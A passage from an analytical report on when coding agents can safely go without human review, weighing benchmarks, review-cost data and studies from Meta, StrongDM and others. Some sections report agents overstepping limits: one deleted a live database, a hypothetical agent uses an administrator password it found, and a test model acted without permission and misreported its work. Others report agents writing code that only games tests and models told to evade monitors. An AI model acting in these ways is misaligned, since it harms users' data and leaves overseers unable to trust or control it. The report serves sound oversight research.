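Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work. Several other explanations for the gap are possible. Some could account for more of it than others, and only some should reassure a team that wants to stop supervising its agents.

**Insiders are faster.** Naam cites an estimate that an expert might be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed. That would reduce the gaps to about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. But ten is the upper limit, and insiders' speed helps explain the gaps only if the companies estimated how long an insider would take, rather than a generally skilled newcomer.

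**Some requests are vague or impossible**, and even a few of these can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 5% of requests can't be completed as written, an agent has to succeed on 84% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's data, that shortens the measured horizon by a factor of 1.5. If 10% are impossible, the factor is nearly three, and if 20% are, the agent can't exceed 80% however short the tasks are. Naam's adjustment already covers some of this for OpenAI, so only what it missed can help explain the factor of 33. Google's nine-minute figure is reported without such an adjustment, which might be one reason it is lower.

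**A task can still succeed after someone intervenes.** If more than 70% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks eventually succeeded, counting assisted successes would raise the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time from 16 minutes to about two and a half hours, a factor of nine. This estimate is generous, because agents probably need less help on short tasks, so counting assisted successes would raise the success rate less for those tasks. It also doesn't apply to unsupervised use, where nobody would give that help.

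But agents may not have needed every intervention, because users also interrupt them when nothing has gone wrong. Impatient users never interrupt METR's agents. If half of the assisted successes at OpenAI would have happened without help, the 80% point would be about 50 minutes, three times Naam's figure.

**Task length and success are both estimates.** If OpenAI's estimates of human time are half what they should be, correcting them would double its 80% horizon and halve the gap. If they are twice what they should be, correcting them would double the gap. A classifier that marks 10% of good work as failed shortens the measured horizon by a factor of nearly three, just as impossible requests do, while one that accepts 20% of bad work makes the horizon look about 1.5 times too long. The second error may be more likely, because finished work often turns out to need correction.

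The benchmark estimate is uncertain too. The longest 80% horizon that METR measured on its earlier tasks was 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That ratio is probably too low, because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, but raising it to 33 depends on extrapolating from the ECI.

| Explanation | How much of the gap it could explain | Would it matter to a team that stopped supervising? |
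|---|---|---|
| Insiders work faster than METR's testers | A factor of 1 to 10 | Yes, if the team estimates tasks in its own hours |
| Some requests are vague or impossible | A factor of 1.5 to 3, less whatever Naam's adjustment covers | Yes, because people would still make them |
| People stepped in when the agent didn't need help | A factor of about 3, if that was true of half the assisted successes | No |
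| The companies misjudged length or success | A factor of 2 or 3 in either direction | No, but the team's own estimates could be just as wrong |
| Naam extrapolated the benchmark too far | A factor of up to about 3 | No |

These factors multiply, so together they could explain the gap even if none of them is extreme. If insiders' speed contributes a factor of four, and unnecessary interventions, underestimated task lengths and extrapolation contribute a factor of two each, the product is 32, almost all of OpenAI's 33-fold gap. But nobody has measured any of these factors in the companies' data, and some of the errors could make the true gap larger than Naam thinks.

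The benchmarks could therefore be accurate for their own tasks even if Naam is right about what to expect at work. A developer who expects a job to take an hour is estimating how long it would take her, and her request may well be vague. She would be unwise to leave the job to an unsupervised agent just because the agent's benchmark horizon is nine hours.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that real-world ability is improving more slowly than the benchmark charts predict. The evidence depends on which success rate is used. Fitting the same kind of curve to OpenAI's March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

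| Fitted horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's 131 days. At 80%, the rate Naam uses, it barely changed, which agrees with his comparison. But each curve is based on only two numbers, and the 80% points lie far outside the range of the data, so a change of a few percentage points in the success rate for either group of tasks could alter the result considerably.

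If the pattern is real, agents are finishing more of the long tasks but still failing a persistent share of the short ones. Vague requests could cause this, since even a better model can't guess what the user wants. It could also happen because people give harder problems to better agents.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress because of how their designers choose tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. Models should improve fastest on those tasks. Ordinary work also includes tasks that agents have long been able to do and others that will stay out of reach for longer.

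A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has been rising by 16.4 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If real-world horizons grew in step with the index, agents would take about 18 months to become as reliable on OpenAI's research tasks as benchmarks suggest they already are. They would take far longer if the 80% point kept rising as slowly as it seems to have since March.

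## What does human review cost, and what happens when it is cut back?

When companies adopt coding agents, changes take about 50% longer to go from submission to merge, and the companies don't measurably finish more software. One company let human review shrink instead. Its developers doubled their output, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise, though that measure misses many of the faults reviewers are meant to catch.

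### Longer reviews at 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied records of more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams. Chen and Stratton worked out when each company started using AI tools, then compared companies that adopted them at different times, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect every company alike, but not the effects of other changes a company made when it adopted agents, such as a reorganization.

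TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* report the main results:

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time from submission to merge | +49% (from 7.0 to 10.5 days) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests where reviewers required changes | Nearly doubled |
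| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed tasks and features | No significant change |

The last row shows the number of tasks and larger features that companies marked as finished in tracking systems such as Jira. Their size and complexity didn't change either, so companies don't seem to have used the extra code to take on bigger tasks. The data are too noisy to rule out a small increase in finished work.

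A pull request can spend most of its time waiting, so the extra three and a half days don't measure the added labor. The number of comments gives a better idea of the work involved. With 23% more pull requests and 35% more comments on each, total comments rise by about 66%, or 46% per reviewer. By March 2026, however, AI reviewers wrote 23.3% of all review comments, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*. If they wrote none before and the totals include their comments, human comments rose by only about 27%, or 12% per reviewer.

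The increase in required changes matters more for unsupervised use. It suggests that reviewers accepted fewer first versions after agents came into use, though they may also have become stricter with code they knew an agent had written.

An earlier version of the study, which covered 500 companies, also found no significant increase in features shipped. Jellyfish offers other explanations in a post about that version. Writing code may never have been the slowest step, and companies may be giving AI mostly low-risk work such as old bugs.

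Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among GitHub developers. With agents that work alongside a developer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below one, a fixed amount of human effort puts a ceiling on output, however much AI a company adds. In the standard formula with equal weights,

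output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, and different weights would move the ceiling. Human effort here also includes design, testing and release, so the estimate doesn't show that review alone is holding companies back.

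### How much human time a better model saves

In early 2025, METR ran the best-designed experiment on developers' time. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. *Not So Fast* (Second Thoughts, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but the error in the developers' own estimates is still a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves.

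METR's follow-up study ran into trouble because taking part meant doing some tasks without AI, and developers had come to expect so much from it. METR (2026) believes it was missing data on the people who use AI most. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once. If someone supervises two one-hour tasks during the same hour, timing each task separately counts two hours of work instead of one. The missing data and the double counting would both tend to hide some of the time AI saves.

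In a METR pilot from November 2026, people needed about 4.4 active hours with Claude Fable 5 to get as far as they did in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a saving of 45%. A team that then took on twice as many tasks would need slightly more of people's time than before, about 8.8 hours for every eight. Since this was a pilot, the exact saving is uncertain, and it could be smaller for work in a large existing project.

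### One person per pull request

In open-source projects, a single person usually handles an agent's pull request. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) classified 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, the same person reviewed the change and committed code to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the change and nobody added code.

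The 78.9% probably overstates how often people fixed the agents' code. Raida and Hou counted a commit as human unless its details included a word such as "codex" or "bot," but agents can commit code under the account of the developer who runs them. Peralta and colleagues inspected pull requests by hand and found almost no revisions to Codex's. It is safer to conclude that one person was responsible for the change, whether or not they edited it.

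Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that maintainers merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that involved several people. The similar rates don't rule out a benefit from a second reviewer, because the two groups did different work, with new features most common in the first and fixes in the second. A second reviewer can also find a bug, have it corrected and approve the merge, which improves the code without changing the merge rate.

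*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors who had little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For pull requests written without AI, the pattern was reversed. Newcomers are less likely to know which other parts of a project depend on the code they change, so their work seems to need more checking.

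People who delegate the most to AI appear to get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. From 2024 to 2026, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

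The review rate dropped below 30% for "fleet operators," the study's term for people who run many agents. Agents don't account for the whole difference, because this group's review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such tools. Comments per thousand lines also fell for every type of pull request, including those without AI, so reviewers may be reading human-written code less closely too.

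### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of a decline in human review comes from a business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate is that AI accounted for a 1.5-fold increase.

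The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The last two columns of this table apply the percentages to that growth, so 100 pull requests at the start become 310 by the end.

| Type of review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person left a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
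| A person approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed it (overlaps with the other rows) | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. There seems to be a limit to how much code people will read closely, although careful reviewers also sometimes approve code without comment.

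The pull requests had also grown, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer who kept up with the number of requests still had more code to read.

Cutting back human review didn't visibly lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

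But these measures could easily miss a real effect. Suppose developers revert 1% of the changes that a person has reviewed and 2% of those that nobody has. When the unreviewed share rises from 11% to 32%, the overall revert rate rises only from 1.11% to 1.32%. Month-to-month variation could hide an increase that small, even though skipping review had doubled each change's risk of being reverted. The company may also have skipped human review mainly for safe changes, which would hide the effect further.

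Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra ones fixed old bugs, which would be a benefit of faster coding, or new bugs that the AI had introduced.

The company also replaced much of the human review with AI review, so its experience is weak evidence about what happens with no review at all. AI review didn't remove the delays either. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size, though they didn't go through more rounds of review.

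*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. This suggests that the tools haven't solved the problem, but it doesn't show that they make it worse, because developers with too much to review may be more likely to turn to AI.

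He and colleagues describe their setting as unusually favorable, with no limits on AI spending and many new repositories. In repositories from before 2022, the increase in output was small and not statistically significant. Teams with old code may therefore be just as tempted to cut review but have less to gain from it.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also found that, overall, pull requests from five coding agents in public projects needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones. But the odds of a revert varied widely by agent, from half to 1.31 times the odds for human pull requests. Developers may have given agents small, well-specified tasks, so the result might not hold for harder work.

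### Surveys about failures

Surveys by New Relic and TestMu AI are more alarming, reporting production failures and merged code that nobody understood. New Relic sells monitoring software and TestMu AI sells testing tools, so both benefit if companies worry about AI-written code. According to IT Brew, GitLab, which sells a platform for developing and releasing software, surveyed 1,528 professionals and found that 85% think AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it.

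These surveys are much weaker evidence than He and colleagues' records. A company could truthfully report that AI code has failed in production whether one AI-written change in 10,000 causes a failure or one in ten does. Without the number of changes and comparable figures for human code, the answers don't show how often AI code fails or whether it fails more often than human code. People may also be more likely to blame AI for a bug if they remember that an agent wrote the code.

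However, surveys can pick up things that the company's records leave out. A count of reverts doesn't show that a team no longer understands its own code, which becomes a problem when the code fails and someone has to repair it quickly.

### Why faults show up at different times

A revert is usually a response to a fault that someone notices soon and can trace to one change. The team also has to be willing to do without that change. Once other code depends on it, or customers have begun to use it, repairing it is often easier than removing it. Other faults do nothing visible until conditions change. The shop's export button could fail in all of these ways:

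| Fault | When someone notices | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| The new button stops the orders page from loading | Within minutes | A revert |
| The last evening's orders are missing | At the end of the month, when the accountant compares totals | A later repair |
| The export exhausts the server's memory | In December, when there are far more orders | An incident, then a repair |
| Anyone with the link can download customers' names | When an attacker or researcher finds it, or never | Possibly nothing |

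He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 14 days, which would be too early to catch most of these faults. Their data also end in April 2026, and AI's share of pull requests rose fastest after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so much of the AI-written code had been in use for less than six months. Vulnerabilities like the extra ones in SWE-chat's vibe-coded commits could take longer than that to surface.

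When a team merges more code each month, faults found long after merging can look rarer than they are. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in January and finds in April that four of them were faulty. If it merges 200 changes in April and divides the four faults by that number, it gets a fault rate of 2%, although the true rate for January's code was at least 4%. Grouping faults by the month the code was merged avoids this error, but the most recent months will still look better than they should because their faults have had less time to be found.

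None of these records measures how many bad changes reviewers would have stopped, which depends on how often reviewers miss them. At the company He and colleagues studied, some of the lost human review may have caught very little, which would also help explain why reverts didn't rise.

### A deleted production database

Some of the worst damage comes from an agent's actions rather than its code. In 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent 12 days building an application with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. On the ninth day, the agent destroyed a live database, as *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* recounts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized.

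The same article describes a similar accident with Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent. A product manager testing it asked it to reorganize some folders. The agent issued commands to move files into a folder that had never existed, and destroyed data. When the destination folder is missing, a move command may treat the folder's name as a new name for the file, in which case each file moved there overwrites the one before.

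In both cases, the agent acted on the false belief that earlier steps had succeeded. It could have caught the second mistake itself by checking whether the folder existed. The first was more dangerous because the agent could change live data without anyone's approval.

Reviewing or reverting the finished code would not have helped in these cases. A revert restores an earlier version of the code, but lost data can be recovered only from a separate copy that the agent couldn't delete.

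## When does the evidence justify leaving a coding agent unsupervised?

Leaving an agent unsupervised makes sense when reviewing its work would cost more than the losses that review would prevent. On current evidence, that holds for small, repetitive changes whose faults show up quickly and are easy to undo, provided the agent can't reach anything valuable. Meta has merged hundreds of thousands of low-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer. There is much less evidence for leaving a whole product to agents.

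### What a review costs and what it saves

A team should review a change when:

cost of review < (chance the output is bad) × (share of bad outputs the reviewer catches) × (loss if one gets through)

Suppose a review costs $60 and catches 80% of bad outputs.

| Chance the output is bad | Loss if one gets through | Benefit of review | Worth $60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $500 | $120 | Yes |
| 5% | $500 | $20 | No |
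| 5% | $50,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

If a bad output causes a $500 loss, review costs more than it saves once fewer than 15% of outputs are bad, and the threshold drops to 0.15% if the loss is $50,000. The same agent can therefore be fine to leave unsupervised on one task but not on another.

The burden of review should include the delay, which grew by about half at companies that adopted agents, and the time wasted when a reviewer sends back good code. If automatic tests run first, both percentages should cover only the faults those tests miss, because a reviewer adds nothing by finding what the tests would have found.

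Rare, very large losses make the average loss hard to estimate. Suppose 999 faults in 1,000 cost $100 each to repair, and the other one leaks customer data and costs $5 million. The average fault then costs about $5,100, and at a 5% fault rate each review is worth $204. But a team that has merged 4,000 changes and found 200 faults has an 82% chance of never having had a leak, in which case it would estimate from its own records that a review is worth $4.

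Reviewers may also be worse at spotting the expensive faults. If they catch 80% of ordinary faults but only 20% of leaks, the benefit of review drops to $54, less than review costs, even though the danger is as great as before. The team would do better to keep the agent away from customer data. It should also estimate the worst case from what the agent could reach and break, since past faults are a poor guide to it. If the worst case would bankrupt the company, the team shouldn't base its decision on averages.

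### Four conditions to check

Each of these conditions lowers either the chance of a bad output or the loss it causes:

1. The team has measured the first-round acceptance rate on the same kind of task, with careful reviewers. To be fairly confident that fewer than 15% of outputs are bad, it needs about 19 good ones in a row. For the 0.15% threshold, it needs about 2,000.
2. Faults show up quickly, before other code or customers depend on the change.
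3. The team can undo the change and its effects.
4. The agent has access only to what the task needs, and can't delete the backups.

An average over all tasks won't satisfy the first condition, given how much OpenAI's agents varied by kind of work.

Meta's RADAR system, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), is the best test of conditions like these. It decides whether a change can land without a human reviewer. Some of the changes come from an internal coding agent that follows standard prompts called runbooks, each for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. Overall, 59% of the agent's changes land without human revisions, but Meta judges each runbook on its own record.

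A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and developers rarely rejected or reverted them. Each change must then pass fixed rules, which exclude areas such as code covered by financial reporting law. It also needs a low score from a model that predicts incidents, and an AI reviewer must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Approved changes wait for a set period in which a person can still object. Daily limits of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook restrict how many bad changes one faulty prompt can make.

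RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes, some written by people, and merged about 332,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

Much of that difference comes from choosing safe changes. Meta's risk model can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging the riskiest 10% of all changes. The flagged changes then have more than 13 times the incident rate of the rest, even if human review prevents no incidents. The published rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, not just the 62% it merged. If all the incidents came from merged changes, the rate for those would be 1.6 times as high, though still very low.

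Meta also had experts examine the incidents, and they apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If that is right, reviewing those changes would have wasted money. But the experts judged in hindsight, and Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) also suggests matching review to risk. A high-risk change would get security checks, tests written by people, a review by the code's owner and a trial release, while documentation would get far less. The table below applies the last three conditions to some common tasks, assuming the agent already has a good record on each.

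| Task | Do faults show quickly? | Can the team undo the harm? | What the agent must reach | Leave it unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix typos in documentation | Not always, but they do little harm | Yes | Text files | Yes |
| Build a demo with invented data | Yes | Yes | Nothing real | Yes |
| Delete unused code | Usually, when the program fails to build | Yes | The project's code | Yes |
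| Install a minor library update | Often | Usually | The code and a download site | Yes, with good tests and a gradual release |
| Add the shop's export button | No, missing orders appear at month's end | Not once the accountant has used the file | Customer orders | No, someone should open the file |
| Change who can see customer data | Perhaps never | Not after a leak | Customer data | No |
| Restructure a live database | Sometimes | Only from a separate backup | Live data | No |

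### Tests in place of a reviewer

Tests can replace some human feedback, but only if they don't repeat the agent's mistakes. Tests that a model writes by reading the finished code often do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model mistook a fault for intended behavior and wrote a test that required it. Similarly, an agent testing the shop's first export could write a test that expects refunds in the file.

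Giving the model a description of what the code should do helps it find faults, but not enough to justify leaving it unsupervised. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of Python functions, model-written tests found at most about 30% of the faults, even though the models had the description and inputs known to trigger the faults.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that writing out a short list of rules and turning each one into a test caught bugs that an equally well-informed tester missed, without rejecting correct code. But the method worked only on small functions where the request had left a case unstated, and it found no bugs in algorithmic logic.

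That result suggests the list matters more than who writes the tests. Tests based on the same request as the code have the same gaps, so a person still has to write down that refunds don't belong in the spreadsheet. The team should also hide some of the tests from the agent.

### A second model

Different models make many of the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this with N-version programming, in which several separately written programs run side by side and vote on each answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote their own version of a missile-defense program. The study then ran a million random inputs through each of the 48 agent-written programs that passed a screening test.

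At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every agent.

Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one input (3 × 0.000387² × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.45).

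*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with 12 mostly older or smaller models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

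Running several versions of a whole product is rarely practical, so most teams would use a second model as a reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while pairing one of its reviews with one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strong model alone did about as well as the mixed pair, so it may simply have been a better reviewer. A weaker model from another company did no better than the original one.

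A model that reviews code can also break it if it is allowed to make edits. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke five working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. Letting a second model reject a change is safer than letting it edit one.

AI reviewers miss a lot, but they are so cheap that they can pay for themselves where human review doesn't. The ones Shen and colleagues tested cost about four cents per review. On average, they caught 41% of bad changes and rejected 9% of good ones. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, 5% of them bad, and each bad one costs $500. Suppose also that a human review costs $60 and catches 80% of bad changes. If a person reviews every change, the team spends $60,000 to prevent $20,000 in losses. If an AI with those average error rates reviews them first and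 a person checks only the 106 or so it rejects, the team spends about $6,400 to prevent $8,200 in losses. A team should measure its own AI reviewer's error rates, since that test was unusually hard.

Reviewers that are copies of the model that wrote the code can share its assumptions. In the project described on techtrenches.dev, one setting hid both the rating buttons and the copy button from visitors who hadn't logged in, and both AI reviewers defended it. The developer saw that copying text is harmless, unlike saving a rating, and had the agent separate the two.

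Adding more rounds of AI review doesn't guarantee a repair either. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes an agent that built a secure way to change a user's email address but left the old, insecure way open. The AI reviewers noticed this in the first round but worded the remedy differently, and the old way was still open when the process stopped after three rounds. Most of Contrast's other runs ended with the problems fixed. The company, which sells security tools, recommends calling in a person whenever the number of serious findings stops falling.

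### Gradual release

In a gradual release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and software restores the old one if errors rise. Of the three substitutes, this is the least likely to repeat the agent's mistakes, because a crash on a customer's screen doesn't depend on any model's interpretation of the request. But it can detect only what the team measures. The software would restore the old version if the shop's order page crashed, but it would treat a spreadsheet with missing orders as a successful download.

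Releasing a change to 1% of users first could cut a $50,000 loss to $500 for faults that show up at that stage. But if 5% of changes are bad, the $60 review is unnecessary only if no more than about 2% of the faults go unnoticed at that stage and reach everyone else. Meta also releases its code in stages, which probably contributes to RADAR's good record, but Adams and colleagues don't measure that effect separately.

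### Good code and bad conduct

An agent can write code that any reviewer would accept and still do something unauthorized while writing it. Suppose the shop's agent lacks permission to read the orders, so it finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses that. The export works, and a reviewer can't tell from the finished code that the agent used the password.

OpenAI gives models very hard or impossible tasks to test whether they go beyond the target they have permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

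That is a big improvement, but it comes from one test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in its own simulations, which also ran without the standard safeguards. Astra took unsanctioned actions in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

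Serious misconduct seems to be much rarer in ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that when OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its internal coding tasks, its monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600 tasks, so a team running 100 tasks a day would see one roughly every 16 days. If each flagged incident cost $50,000, the average loss would be $31 per task, and reading the finished code would prevent little of it.

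A model can also get better at working alone while its conduct gets worse. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which completed difficult tasks without help more often than earlier models, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. In safety tests, it went ahead without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done, according to the Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Judged only by its completion rate, it would have seemed more suitable for unsupervised use than its predecessor.

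A team therefore needs separate protection against misconduct, such as narrow permissions, a log that the agent can't alter, and a monitor that can stop it. But monitors have limits. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, at least when testers told the model to evade detection.

### Should a person read every change?

StrongDM, whose software manages access to companies' systems, has gone furthest in the other direction. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team there whose rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy thinks models since late 2024 have been good enough that long agent runs tend to become more correct instead of accumulating errors.

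The team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough, because agents wrote code that did nothing except pass them. It now writes scenarios, which describe what users need to do, and keeps them outside the code, often where the agents can't see them. An AI judge estimates the share of scenario runs that would satisfy a user. Agents also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

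According to StrongDM, people in this system still define what the software should do, which situations it must handle and what limits apply.

The independent developer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed by its working demonstrations. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective. He still considers it an open question how to prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. The team partly addressed this by checking its imitations against the services' public software libraries, a standard that its own agents hadn't written.

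Willison also worries about the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, which would pay for 16 of the $60 reviews. Some of that money goes on writing the code, but a team whose engineers each merge only a few changes a day could afford to read them all. McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but he gives no figures for faults or incidents, so we can't tell how reliable the results are. The AI judge is a particular concern because the one in the Remote Labor Index accepted more than twice as many of the newer models' projects as people did.

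A developer's article on techtrenches.dev, *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture*, argues for reading the code, because someone will eventually have to repair a feature that an engineer merged from a phone on the way to work, and the repair will go badly if nobody ever read it. The article cites a study of 807 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, in which the early gain in speed faded but a 41% rise in code complexity persisted. It also cites figures showing fewer bugs at first and 12% more over six months.

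Those data are mostly from 2025 or earlier, and they describe the effects of using AI, not of leaving its code unread. The developer's project is better evidence for the value of human judgment, because he caught a design mistake that two AI reviewers had defended. But he also relies heavily on automatic checks, which he finds enforce standards better than written instructions do.

The two sides disagree about several facts that nobody has measured well. One is how many of the faults that a careful reader would find also show up in hidden scenarios. Another is how often unread code fails a year or more after release, when nobody remembers the original request clearly. They also disagree about whether an agent can then repair code that no person understands, which would make unread code much less of a liability.

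Meta could help answer the first two questions by sending a random sample of RADAR's approved changes to human reviewers and following both groups for a year. Adams and colleagues also point out that developers learn about each other's code by reviewing it. They think Meta loses little of this learning now, because RADAR handles unusually simple changes, but the loss could grow as RADAR takes on more.

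Better data wouldn't settle who should be responsible for the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach upends the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't ready for it. A company can make someone responsible for a change without requiring anyone else to read it. At Meta, for example, people can skip review of changes they write themselves only if they are tied to an on-call team that deals with failures. People who insist on reading every change would say that this identifies who has to fix a failure but doesn't ensure that they understand the code well enough to do it.
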